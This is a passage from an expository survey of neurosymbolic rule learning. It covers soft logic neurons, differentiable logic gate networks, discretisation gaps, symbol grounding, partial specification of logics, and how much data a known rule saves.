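Training such a network is difficult because a product of many numbers below 1 is close to zero, and so are its gradients. A neuron with 100 inputs that each contribute a factor of 0.9 outputs only 0.00003. To also keep the rounded network close to the continuous one, Wang and colleagues clipped weights to between 0 and 1 after each update and set a random selection of them to 0 or 1 during training, so that the rest could adapt. They report that the resulting rules outperformed other leading methods on 12 public datasets and were nearly as simple as a small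 decision tree. The designer chooses the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, and every numerical feature has to be divided into intervals before training.

Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, avoid the long products. Their neuron adds up its inputs like an ordinary one, with −1 for false and 1 for true, and gets its logical behaviour from a constrained offset β:

$$y = \tanh\Bigl(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Bigr) \qquad \beta = \delta\Bigl(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Bigr)$$

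The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With δ = 1, the neuron acts as an AND. For two inputs with weights of 6, the offset is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the total is 12 − 6 = 6, and the output is close to 1. If only one is true, the weighted inputs cancel out, leaving −6, and the output is close to −1. With δ = −1, the offset becomes +6 and the neuron acts as an OR. A negative weight represents NOT. During training, δ moves gradually from 0 to its final value, so the network starts as an ordinary one with gradients suitable for training.

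This design handled much longer rules than symbolic search did. In one experiment, the network had to learn small patterns in a graph, and the rules averaged 37 conditions. The network reached a median accuracy of 99% after conversion to hard rules, whereas FastLAS, a symbolic rule learner, had not finished after 16 hours. The designer still set the number of rules and the maximum number of variables.

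### Learning the gate at each node

In soft AND and OR networks, the operation at each node is fixed and the network learns which inputs take part. Differentiable logic gate networks instead fix each node's inputs and learn its operation. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which every node receives two inputs from the previous layer. The program picks these connections at random before training. Each node then learns which of the 16 possible logical operations on two inputs to perform, such as AND, OR, "first input only" or "always true".

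During training, a node computes all 16 operations in a soft form and averages the results with softmax weights. If the weights are 0.7 for AND and 0.3 for OR, inputs of 1 and 0 produce 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. After training, each node keeps only its highest-weighted operation, so this one becomes AND and outputs 0 for the same inputs. The last layer has one group of nodes per class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most nodes outputting 1.

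The finished network runs very fast because it consists of the same operations as computer hardware, but it is much less useful as an explanation. Yousefi and colleagues' default network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 12 layers of about 256,000 nodes each. Each of these three million nodes performs a simple logical operation, but no one could read the whole network as a set of rules. The designer fixes the depth, the width and the random wiring.

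### Why accuracy falls on discretisation

All these methods end with discretisation, which turns the learned continuous weights into true-or-false rules. These rules can be less accurate than the network that produced them, and researchers call the difference the discretisation gap.

One cause is that a soft neuron can represent more than a single rule. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AND neuron of Cingillioglu and Russo's kind with weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. Its offset is 6 − 18 = −12. If every input matches the sign of its weight, the total is 18 − 12 = 6. A wrong value on an input with a weight of ±2 lowers the total by 4, so the neuron still outputs "true". Two such errors lower it to −2, and one error on an input with a weight of −6 lowers it to −6. The neuron has therefore learned that inputs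 1 and 5 must be false and that at least two of the other three conditions must hold.

Discretisation usually removes all weights below some threshold and sets the rest to full strength. No threshold works for this neuron. A rule that keeps all five conditions misses three of the four situations in which the neuron outputs "true". A rule that keeps only the two conditions with large weights holds in eight situations, and four of them are wrong. Baugh and colleagues instead split the neuron into three rules, each of which leaves out one of the conditions with small weights, so there are more rules to read. They prove that an exact split always exists for an AND neuron with true-or-false inputs, although their method still applies a threshold to the OR layer.

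In *pix2rule*, the loss of accuracy from thresholding ranged from negligible to total. Cingillioglu and Russo trained a network to find objects in an image, work out relations between them and apply learned rules. The tasks were true-or-false questions, such as whether shapes are the same. The table gives median accuracy on shapes that were not in the training set.

| Task | Training images | Continuous weights | Hard rules |
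|---|---|---|---|
| "Between" | 1,000 | 100% | 97% |
| All four tasks in one network | 1,000 | 99% | 55% |
| All four tasks in one network | 5,000 | 99% | 92% |
| "XOccurs" | 1,000 | 98% | 51% |
| "XOccurs" | 5,000 | 96% | 51% |

For "XOccurs", the readable rules were 51% accurate, which is close to guessing on a true-or-false question, so they explained nothing about a network that was nearly always right. In the graph experiment, the readable rules were at most one percentage point less accurate than the network. The inputs in that experiment were already symbols, whereas the network in this one had to produce symbols from images.

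The gap is smaller in logic gate networks. In networks with six layers, Yousefi and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 98.33% to 98.16% on MNIST and from 52.04% to 50.72% on CIFAR-10. But the gap grew with depth. In the 12-layer network, 49.81% of the nodes still spread their weight across the 16 operations almost as evenly as before training, and replacing each mixture with a single operation changed the inputs to later layers.

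Yousefi and colleagues instead train with hard choices from the start. They add random noise to each node's weights, and the node performs only the operation with the highest resulting score. They still compute the gradient from the soft average. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the gap by 98%, left no undecided nodes and made training 4.5 times as fast. They attribute the improvement to the noise, which they say favours solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss.

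However, a small gap doesn't prove that the rules are the best available. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that even a perfectly trained soft network, with almost all of each node's probability on one choice, can become a poor discrete network. In the example, the correct prediction is 0.64 and the network has 1,000 nodes, each of which adds 0.064 to the prediction if it outputs 1. Every node assigns 99% probability to always outputting 0, so in the soft network each contributes 1% of 0.064, for a total of 0.64. Discretisation rounds all the nodes to 0, and the prediction becomes 0. A discrete network with ten nodes set to 1 would have been perfect, but this can't be determined from any single node's weights.

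This is a worst case, and the losses in Gerlach's experiments were modest. On CIFAR-10, one type of network reached 64.6% accuracy when discretisation came at the end of training. Fixing all the gates after two thirds of the training steps raised this to 66.4%. A more careful method, which fixed each gate only once its predicted effect on the loss was favourable, reached 66.3%. Gerlach concludes that the network benefits mainly from training with hard gates, and that the exact schedule matters less.

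### Learning concepts and rules together

When the input is an image, the rules need concepts to refer to. In their main image experiments, Evans and Grefenstette supplied these by connecting ∂ILP to a digit classifier already trained on labelled digits. In a further experiment, they trained the classifier's last layer together with the rules. One task was to learn the predecessor relation, with only "successor" given. The model learned to misread the image of each digit *n* as 9 − *n*, which turns "one less" into "one more", so it got the right answers by using "successor" directly.

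SATNet addresses both problems with a layer based on maximum satisfiability, or MAXSAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. The network learns the clauses and stores them as a matrix with a row for each clause and a column for each proposition. To make the problem differentiable, SATNet replaces each true-or-false value with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction. The angle between this arrow and a fixed "true" arrow determines how true the proposition is. The layer finds the arrows that best satisfy the current clauses, and training then adjusts the matrix using gradients of the error. SATNet needs no rule templates, but the designer chooses the number of clauses and helper propositions. The matrix contains arbitrary real numbers, so it isn't a readable list of rules.

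SATNet became known for learning to solve Sudoku from pictures without being given the rules. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and Lipson, 2023; first presented in 2020) showed that this success depended on labels identifying the individual digit images. Without those labels, SATNet's accuracy on test puzzles was 0%. It could learn the rules of Sudoku when it had the digits, but it did not learn which image stood for which digit.

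*Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) fixed this failure by adding a self-supervised training stage, in which the network learns from the images before it is trained on any puzzle solutions. The combined system reached full accuracy without digit labels. The original failure therefore lay in how the model learned its concepts, since good concepts were enough to make the rule layer work.

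*Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) uses a simpler kind of rule, a lookup table. For adding two digits, the table has a row for each first symbol and a column for each second symbol, and each cell holds adjustable weights for the 19 possible sums. The extractor reads both images, and the model chooses one symbol for each, then one sum from the corresponding cell. It makes these choices with a policy, an idea from reinforcement learning, usually taking the most probable option but sometimes trying another.

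Suppose the extractor assigns a confidence of 0.8 to its first symbol and 0.9 to its second, and the cell assigns 0.6 to the answer 8. The model then outputs 8 with a confidence of 0.6, because the Gödel version of AND takes the lowest of the three values. Training raises that lowest value if the label is 8 and lowers it otherwise. The choices are discrete throughout, so the table can be read off directly without a final rounding step.

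*Deep Symbolic Learning* reports accuracy comparable to that of leading systems that were given the addition rule. The table is the method's weak point because it doesn't use any structure in the rule. It needs a cell for every combination of digits, so two digits require 100 cells and six would require a million. Longer sums work only because the model applies the same small table to one column after another, and the paper leaves larger search spaces to future work. The designer sets the number of symbols and how tables combine. The symbols have no preset meanings, so the model may use its "symbol 4" for images of a 7 as long as the table matches.

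### First-order rules from images and sequences

A lookup table can't express a rule about arbitrary objects, such as "X is the grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z who is a parent of Y". *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents γILP, a system that learns such rules when the objects are unlabeled images. γILP first converts each image into a list of numbers with a pre-trained network. It then groups similar images into clusters, which take the place of labels.

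To learn a rule, γILP assigns images to variables. In a positive example, X and Y are a pair of images for which the target relation holds, and in a negative example, a random image replaces X. The network has one input for each condition that could appear in the rule. With three variables, each of the four given relations can hold between six ordered pairs, which gives 4 × 6 − 1 = 23 conditions once the conclusion itself is excluded. The weights of each rule add up to 1, and after training the rule consists of the conditions whose weights exceed a threshold. The process is differentiable, so clusters and rules can adapt to each other.

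γILP can also work on images for which no one has defined any relations. It then learns rules with placeholder predicates, and a language model that can process images suggests names for them, based on the objects that each variable stands for. Gao and colleagues report strong results on standard relational data, on images with given relations, and on Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of simple shapes whose class depends on how the shapes are arranged. An earlier system from the same line of work, NeurRL (2025), learns rules from raw time series.

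Gao and colleagues stress that γILP needs no logic templates, but it still restricts the form of the rules. The designer sets the number of variables and the number of clusters. When no relations are given, these numbers must be equal so that each variable stands for one kind of object. When a rule for a relation between X and Y has one extra variable, the system favours chains that connect X to a third object and that object to Y, as in the grandparent rule.

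Other researchers deliberately keep the two problems apart. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, train a network to recognise the shape, colour, size, material and position of objects, using labels for only some of the images. They then pass its predictions to Popper, a symbolic rule learner. Their main experiments use CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple solids. By varying the share of labelled images, they could see how good the concepts must be before a given rule becomes learnable:

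| Labelled images | Shape accuracy | Colour accuracy | "Contains a yellow sphere" | "Large blue sphere and small yellow sphere" | "Blue sphere in front of yellow cube" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4% | 21.8% | learned | not learned | not learned |
| 25% | 84.1% | 82.1% | learned | learned | not learned |
| 75% | 89.4% | 89.2% | learned | learned | learned |

The easiest rule was learnable from 700 labelled images out of 70,000. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the network recognising shapes fairly accurately, but shape alone cannot separate yellow spheres from other spheres, so the network may also have recognised yellow better than most colours. The two harder rules each need several concepts to be right at once, which makes errors more likely. If shape and colour were each right 84% of the time, independently, both would be right for one object 71% of the time and for two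 objects about half the time. The rule about a sphere in front of a cube also depends on positions, and the average position error was about one and a half times as large at 25% supervision as at 75%.

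## What it means to specify a logic in part

All of these rule learners start with some structure given. Evans and Grefenstette gave ∂ILP templates for its clauses, so in the road-map problem it could choose only among 464 definitions of "reach". In a partially specified logic, people fix some parts of a logical structure in advance and leave the rest to learning. The hypothesis space that remains is the clearest measure of how much they have fixed. It holds one formula if they write the complete rule, and every formula of the language if they write nothing. A partial specification leaves a set of intermediate size, from which learning picks one formula. Bizzaro and Daniele build their Logic of Hypotheses on this definition. Its choice operator stands for exactly one formula out of a listed set, so a short expression can describe a large space.

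### Counting the rules left open

The sprinkler example has three propositions: *a* for "it is raining", *b* for "the sprinkler is on" and *c* for "the pump is running". Suppose an engineer wants a garden controller to learn when to send a warning, and the right rule is *a* ∧ *b*, because nobody should water a garden in the rain. The propositions can be true or false in eight combinations, and a rule assigns "warn" or "don't warn" to each. That makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, counting formulas that agree on all eight combinations as the same rule.

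| What the engineer gives | Rules left open | Number | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any answer for each of the eight combinations | 256 | 8 |
| The rule is an AND of literals | Each proposition is positive, negated or absent | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 4.75 |
| The rule is *a* AND one other literal | a ∧ b, a ∧ c, a ∧ ¬b, a ∧ ¬c | 4 | 2 |
| The whole rule | a ∧ b | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers a learner needs, at best, to settle on one. With nothing given, the learner has to see the right answer for all eight combinations. With four rules left, two examples are enough if all three propositions are true in one and the other differs only in that the pump is off. If the answer is "warn" both times, the rule is *a* ∧ *b*, and each of the other three rules gives a different pair of answers. Examples from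 dry days don't help, because none of the four rules gives a warning when it isn't raining. Formal bounds on how many examples a learner needs start from the same kind of count.

The table counts rules rather than formulas, which matters because several formulas can express the same rule. In an example from Bizzaro and Daniele, a formula has two gaps joined by AND, and each gap can be filled with *a* or *b*. The four ways to fill the gaps give only three rules (*a*, *b*, and *a* ∧ *b*), because *b* ∧ *a* means the same as *a* ∧ *b*. The difference can be much larger. If the engineer asks for an OR of three literals and allows repeats, there are 6³ = 216 formulas but only 27 rules.

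On this measure, methods that learn their rules from data differ widely in how much they leave open. The 464 possible definitions in the road-map problem come to less than 9 bits, slightly more than the 8 bits for a completely unknown rule about three propositions. The 19^100 possible rules for adding two digits come to about 425 bits.

In *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), Cropper and Dumančić explain that an unrestricted hypothesis space in first-order logic is infinite, so every system needs a language bias, meaning restrictions on what a hypothesis may look like. A user might cap the number of variables, conditions or rules. Even a system that is given no rules therefore learns them in a language that somebody chose.

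### Six forms of partial specification

People can know part of a logic in different ways. Several examples below come from a problem that Bizzaro and Daniele constructed, in which a model predicts whether an area has a high risk of wildfire. The risk is high if there is fuel, the conditions are dry and something could start a fire.

| What people give | Example | What learning has to settle |
|---|---|---|
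| A pool of candidate rules, some of which hold | 15 proposed rules about wildfire, of unknown quality | Which rules to keep |
| Groups of alternatives, with one rule to pick from each | Four definitions of "fuel", six of "dry" and five of "trigger" | Which definition to use in each group |
| A sound but incomplete rule base | The definition of "fuel" is certain, the rest is open | The missing rules |
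| A rule with a gap | A sorting program without its comparison step | The content of the gap |
| A required rule template | Every rule must be an OR of three literals | Everything except the form |
| An approximate rule base to be revised | A draft rule, "warn if it is raining and the pump is running" | Which parts to change |

The learner can keep or drop each rule in a pool of 15 candidates, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible selections. If the same 15 rules come in groups of 4, 6 and 5, and exactly one rule per group is right, 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 selections remain. If the fuel rule is certain and the eleven candidates in the other two groups form a pool, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048. Some selections amount to the same rule. For example, one candidate defines fuel as "forest" and another as "forest and dry vegetation", and keeping both has the same effect as keeping only the second.

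The errors an incomplete rule base makes depend on how its rules combine. In the wildfire problem, the rules are conditions joined by AND, so a missing rule makes the model predict a high risk too often. In a logic program, each clause is another way to derive the conclusion. Marra and colleagues note that adding a clause increases such a program's coverage, so a program with a missing clause derives too few conclusions.

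Marra and colleagues call a program with gaps a sketch. In their example, the user writes a program that sorts numbers or strings but leaves out the comparison. A symbolic expression or a neural network can fill the gap, because the rest of the program fixes only the gap's inputs and outputs. However, the user needs to know roughly how the program is structured, and it isn't always obvious which part to leave open.

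One rule template for first-order logic is "P(X, Y) if Q(X, Z) and R(Z, Y)". If P is "grandparent" and the only available relations are "father" and "mother", the template allows four clauses, all of which are needed to define a grandparent completely. In *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), Cropper and Morel describe such templates as a much stronger bias than a list of the predicates that may appear in a rule, and say the main difficulty is knowing which templates to use. One intermediate option is a mode declaration, with which the user can state, for instance, that "parent" may occur at most twice in a rule, since nobody has more than two parents. Bizzaro and Daniele mention that templates also have a practical use when another program accepts only rules in a particular format.

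The definition based on hypothesis space fits an approximate rule base less well, because any part of the rule base may be wrong. Feldman and colleagues (1991), in *Incremental Refinement of Approximate Domain Theories*, worked with rule bases that could be incomplete, incorrect or both, and attached belief values to parts of each clause to guide corrections. No rule is strictly excluded here, but the learner prefers rules close to those in the initial rule base. The lecture slide *Theory Revision* lists minimal change as a goal and edit distance as a way to evaluate the result.

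Suppose the engineer's draft is *a* ∧ *c*, and each edit adds or deletes one literal. Of the 27 ANDs of literals, five are within one edit of the draft (including the draft itself), 12 are within two, and all 27 are within five. The right rule, *a* ∧ *b*, is two edits away. A draft gives the learner an order in which to search, and it excludes candidates only if someone sets a maximum number of edits.

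### Other things that may be unknown

Four other kinds of missing information are easy to confuse with a missing piece of logic, and one is uncertainty about facts. Marra and colleagues illustrate it with a program in ProbLog, the probabilistic logic language on which DeepProbLog builds. A burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.05, and either one sets off an alarm, so the probability of an alarm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. The program contains all the rules but leaves uncertain whether there is a burglary today. That can change from day to day, whereas an unknown rule is the same for every example. Bizzaro and Daniele make the same distinction between probabilistic facts, which describe a distribution over possible worlds, and their own choices, which range over hypotheses. A user can encode a choice between rules as a probabilistic fact, but the result is a single definite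 program only if the probabilities end up at 0 or 1.

A rule can also be known when its strength is not. Markov logic networks attach a weight to each rule, and situations that break the rule become less likely as the weight grows. In another example from Marra and colleagues, the rule that people smoke if a smoker influences them has a weight of 2. All else being equal, a situation that breaks this rule for one pair of people is e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely than one that doesn't. Learning the weights for a fixed set of rules is called parameter learning, and it can use any curve-fitting technique. Learning the rules themselves is called structure learning, which is a combinatorial search and is much harder.

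The border between the two is not sharp, because a rule with a weight of zero has the same effect as no rule. ∂ILP and several other systems find their rules by parameter learning, with weights on all the clauses that fit their templates. Marra and colleagues warn that the irrelevant clauses never quite disappear. If 1,000 irrelevant clauses each had an independent probability of 0.001 of applying to an example, at least one would apply 63% of the time.

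Labels may be missing even when the logic is complete, as when Xu and colleagues used their exactly-one rule on mostly unlabelled pictures. Concept labels may be missing too. In the version of the wildfire problem that Bizzaro and Daniele call "full knowledge", the model has the correct rule from the start, so the hypothesis space for the rule contains one formula. But two of its nine propositions, "forest" and "dry vegetation", have to come from an image, and the network must learn to recognise them without labels for either. Tiwari and colleagues instead had concept labels for some images but no rules.

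### Is there a single spectrum?

Bizzaro and Daniele place knowledge injection and rule induction at opposite ends of a spectrum, with partial specifications between them. This spectrum fits the garden controller exactly, because each row of the table describes a subset of the row above it, so every step down only removes rules. It also fits sketches, since a less strict sketch, according to Marra and colleagues, brings the search space closer to the scale of learning the whole structure.

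But two specifications can leave the same number of rules without leaving the same rules. "An AND of literals" leaves 27 rules for the controller, and so does "an OR of three literals". The two sets share only seven rules, namely the six single literals and the rule that always warns. The right rule, *a* ∧ *b*, is only in the first set, so a learner restricted to ORs will never find it, however many examples it sees.

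Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, already separated these two properties. They call a restriction strong if it leaves few hypotheses and correct if the target is among them. In their example, a learner must predict which blocks are stable on a table after seeing that a small blue cube is stable and a small red sphere is not. If it may refer only to size and colour, it can conclude that small blue blocks are stable, which fits both examples but wrongly predicts that a small blue sphere is stable. If it may refer only to shape, it learns that cubes are stable and correctly predicts that the small blue sphere is not.

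In a less obvious case of the wildfire problem, both specifications are correct. Some experts offer three groups of alternatives, which leaves 120 selections open, while others are certain only of the fuel rule, which leaves 2,048. The first specification gives more information if we measure by the number of selections it rules out, but neither set of open selections contains the other, and they share just 30. The first experts haven't decided what counts as fuel, and the second haven't committed to exactly one dryness rule and one trigger rule. It isn't clear which specification helps a learner more. The fuel rule refers to both of the concepts that the network has to learn from images, so knowing it may help more than the 2 bits needed to pick one rule out of four would suggest.

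Some knowledge enlarges the hypothesis space. Marra and colleagues calculate that *N* predicates allow *N*^*l* clauses with *l* conditions, ignoring variables. Ten predicates and three conditions give 1,000 clauses, and if an expert adds ten more predicates, there are 8,000. The added predicates may still be essential. Cropper and Dumančić describe a learner that must find the last letter of a word. With a relation for "the rest of the word after the first letter", it can learn a short program that returns the first letter if nothing follows it and otherwise looks for the last letter of the rest. Without this relation, the hypothesis space may not contain the program. On a scale that equates more knowledge with fewer hypotheses, supplying this relation would count as reducing the learner's knowledge.

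Two specifications can leave exactly the same set open but guide the search through it differently. Gordon and desJardins call this a procedural bias, as opposed to a representational bias, which defines the set. The engineer's draft rule is a procedural bias. Bizzaro and Daniele introduce a milder one by listing an option twice, which makes learning favour that option without adding or removing any formula. The amount of logic given is therefore a useful scale only for nested specifications. Comparing any others also requires knowing whether the right rule is available and where the search starts.

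Researchers who do use a scale disagree about what it measures. Marra and colleagues place systems such as ∂ILP, which look for a structure by learning parameters, in the middle. Bizzaro and Daniele put ∂ILP at one end of their spectrum, with the methods that induce rules from data. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) uses four separate spectra, for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Its learning spectrum starts with hand-written knowledge and no learning, then moves to learning from data alone, and then to learning guided by knowledge. Towards the far end are systems that also change the knowledge they use, as Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof does when it proposes new lemmas. Bizzaro and Daniele put hand-written rules and pure data at opposite ends, but on this spectrum both come before the methods that combine them.

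Most taxonomies of neurosymbolic methods order the field by something else:

| Taxonomy | What it sorts by |
|---|---|
| Marra and colleagues | Seven dimensions, one of which is whether a system learns parameters or structure |
| *Defining neurosymbolic AI* | Language, semantics and parametrisation |
| Fenske and colleagues | Syntax, semantics, inference and integration |
| Schmid | How closely the data-driven and knowledge-based parts merge, or whether one can turn into the other |
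| *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* | The task |

The definition in *Defining neurosymbolic AI* covers models and inference but deliberately leaves out learning, so it does not distinguish rules written by a person from rules found by a learner. *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* (Schmid, 2026) puts DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks in the same class because both can translate between symbolic and neural representations in either direction. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) started from 172 papers and grouped methods by purpose, which suits a practitioner who needs a method for a given task.

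Fenske, Romero Schellhorn and colleagues (2026) complain in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape* that "learning" can mean adjusting weights, inducing rules or estimating parameters, depending on the community. Two papers can therefore both report a system that learns with logic, even if one system started with every rule and the other with none.

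## The case for giving part of the logic and learning the rest

The case for working between knowledge injection and rule induction rests on four claims:

1. Experts often know some of the rules for a task but not all of them.
2. A model bound to incomplete or wrong rules inherits their faults.
3. Learning everything from data wastes what people know and may break rules that have to hold.
4. Methods built for either extreme are bad at expressing anything in between.

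Bizzaro and Daniele give a short version of this argument to motivate their Logic of Hypotheses. Each claim in the argument faces a serious objection. Another serious objection, to the whole project, is that large pre-trained models may have made it unnecessary.

### Experts often know some of the rules

Bizzaro and Daniele point out that methods for hand-written rules assume the rules are good, but in practice people may still have to revise or complete them. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, also expect existing knowledge to be incomplete, to contain some errors and to need frequent revision. Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, reviewed 23 systems that combine neural networks with answer set programming, a logic language well suited to rules with exceptions. People wrote the logic by hand in 11 of them,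 and six more learned rules with the help of extensive hand-written knowledge. Rader and Russo say such knowledge takes a lot of work to write down and is sometimes impossible to obtain.

None of these papers measured how much experts know, though, and the usual benchmarks don't measure it either. Everyone knows how to add, so a researcher who withholds the addition rule is only simulating ignorance. The wildfire problem is synthetic too.

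Better evidence comes from programs that researchers treated as complete. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) tests two. One works out how two people in a short text are related, and for some texts it can't deduce the answer even from the correct facts. The other identifies plants from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf, using a decision tree from a forestry database. People who looked at the photographs hardly agreed on the texture, so the tree relies on a feature that the images may not show. In both cases people had useful rules that were not enough for the task, though two cases can't establish how common this problem is.

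### Faulty rules can hide behind correct answers

The family program also illustrates the second claim. Stein and colleagues used it to train a network with Scallop, the relative of DeepProbLog. For one text, the program could not derive an answer from the correct facts. The trained network instead output that Benjamin is the son of Timothy, which was false but let the program derive the right answer. The faulty rules had caused an error in the learned concepts, which a developer who checked only the accuracy of the answers would not have seen.

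To find out how common this was, Stein and colleagues looked at questions that the trained system got right and an untrained alternative with the same program got wrong. Among these questions, the trained system's facts were correct in none of the family-text cases and 14% of the cases from CLEVR, the set of computer-generated scenes. Choosing questions this way favours those on which the program itself fails, so the figures don't describe the system's answers in general.

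One objection is that a model doesn't have to be bound to its rules. d'Avila Garcez and Odense distinguish strong encoding, which sets the network's weights to implement the rules, from soft encoding, which adds the rules to the loss. Training can erase a strongly encoded rule, and soft encoding can lead to a compromise when the rules and the data conflict.

But the compromise is the same whichever side is wrong. Suppose a rule demands a warning in some situation and the labels for that situation never contain one. If the network gives the warning a probability *p*, the loss from the labels is −ln(1 − *p*), and a penalty with weight λ adds −λ ln *p*. The total is lowest at

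$$p = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1 the network settles at 0.5, and with λ = 0.1 at 0.09. A small weight is right if the rule is faulty and a large one if the rule is sound and the labels are mistaken, but the developer has to choose the weight without knowing which is the case. Training also leaves a faulty rule unchanged, so there is no corrected version to read or reuse. A method that can reject or replace a rule avoids both problems, provided the faulty rules can be identified from the data.

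### How much data a known rule saves

The third claim has a standard mathematical form. Suppose a finite hypothesis space *H* contains the right rule, the examples are independent random draws, and the learner picks any rule that fits all of them. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. A bad rule gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits *m* examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). To keep this below a chosen limit δ, it is enough to have

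$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives this proof and credits the theorem to Leslie Valiant. The table applies the theorem with ε = δ = 0.05, which means a 95% chance of finding a rule that is right at least 95% of the time.

| What is left open | Size of the space | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule for adding two digits | 19^100 | 5,949 |
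| A space of 20 bits | 2^20 | 338 |
| Which of 15 wildfire rules to keep | 2^15 | 268 |
| Any rule for the garden controller | 2^8 | 171 |
| A space of 5 bits | 2^5 | 130 |
| *a* AND one other literal | 4 | 88 |

Each halving of the space of formulas reduces the number of examples needed by about 14. Narrowing the space from 2^20 formulas to 2^5 therefore saves about 208 examples. That is a large saving if each example is a medical diagnosis, but it hardly matters if examples are easy to get.

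Restricting a rule's form can save more examples when there are many features. UW-Madison's lecture slides *Learning Theory Part 1* include an example of learning a rule over 100 true-or-false features, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If the rule may be any AND of literals, 2,290 examples are enough, compared with 318 if it must be a small decision tree that uses only two of the features.

These numbers are upper limits and are often loose. Two well-chosen examples can settle the garden controller's last four rules, where the formula gives 88. The formula also leaves out three difficulties that matter more in practice than the size of the space.

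The space may not contain the right rule. If the garden controller needs an AND and the engineer allows only ORs, even the best available rules, such as "warn if it is raining", are wrong in two of the eight possible situations. If all eight are equally likely, no amount of data brings the error below 25%. With no restriction, 171 examples would probably have brought it below 5%. The slides give a version of the bound that doesn't assume the space contains the right rule. It requires ten times as many examples at ε = 0.05, and guarantees only that the error on new cases is at most five percentage points above the error on the training examples.

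Finding a rule that fits is a separate problem. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* notes that any efficient method for learning certain kinds of grammar from example sentences would break widely used encryption such as RSA. A smaller space of candidate rules is sometimes harder to search.

Finally, the theorem applies to examples in which the learner is given the concepts. If it were given the digits, fewer than 6,000 labelled pairs would be enough to learn addition with no knowledge of the rule. When it is given images, it also has to learn to recognize the digits. Marconato and colleagues present a theorem about this case. Their theorem assumes that the rules are completely correct and puts no limits on the concept extractor. Under these assumptions, if several combinations of concepts fit the same label, some extractor predicts every label correctly but has an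 arbitrarily large concept error.

Using the same network to read each image separately can help, depending on the rule. When two digits are equal, each digit gives a different sum, which is enough to ensure that very accurate sums require accurate digits. Labels based only on whether two bits differ give no such assurance, as with the coins labelled "same" or "different". Even with a favourable rule, the number of examples needed for the guarantee that Marconato and colleagues describe grows roughly with 1/ε^*k* for *k* images. For two images and ε = 0.05, that factor is 400, compared with 20 in the simpler bound. Learning part of the rules too allows still more wrong solutions.

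The wildfire dataset has 2,048 samples. If the model had direct access to all nine propositions, a quarter of those samples would satisfy the bound for the pool of 15 candidate rules. Any large benefit from extra knowledge in this problem must therefore come mainly from easier search or better concepts rather than from having fewer candidate rules.

### Rules that have to hold

A rule that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong in all the cases that matter most. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a thousand cases, 338 random examples have a 71% chance of containing none. A learned rule could then fit all the data and still be wrong every time the danger arises. The bound also applies only to new cases from the same source as the training examples, not to unfamiliar conditions.

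A rule supplied by a person doesn't depend on how many examples of it the data contain. Chiatti and colleagues cite the requirement that a system never enter an unsafe state, and note that learning from data alone offers limited control over what the system learns. One remedy they describe is an extra layer that gives zero probability to every forbidden output. The layer works as intended only if the network recognises the relevant concepts correctly, since a rule about pedestrians can't protect a pedestrian the network doesn't recognise.

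The main objection to giving a network part of the logic comes from the history of AI. According to d'Avila Garcez and Odense, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that results have improved when networks were freer to find patterns without expert guidance. They accept this where the expert knowledge is inflexible, but reply that purely data-driven learning has persistent problems with reliability, fairness, and data and energy use. They conclude only that expert knowledge may still have some benefit, and that it must provide something the network couldn't easily have learned from the data.

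The evidence on hand-written rules fits this conclusion. Xu and colleagues' exactly-one rule helped a great deal with 100 labeled examples but not at all with the full dataset. When examples are plentiful, the stronger reason to supply a rule is that it must always hold.

### Has inductive logic programming already filled the gap?

The fourth claim looks doubtful because inductive logic programming systems have long combined given knowledge with learned rules. *Inductive logic programming at 30* explains that the given knowledge can include general definitions, so one line defining addition covers infinitely many numbers. Some of the neurosymbolic systems in Rader and Russo's survey also learn rules within hand-written knowledge.

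In Rader and Russo's example, adapted from a system called NSIL, the system receives about ten lines of code to help it learn to add two digits. The code specifies that the answer depends on both digits, that each pair has only one answer, and that a learned rule may refer only to a digit or to the sum of two digits, which leaves very little to learn. Rader and Russo expect realistic tasks to need a substantial amount of such hand-written code.

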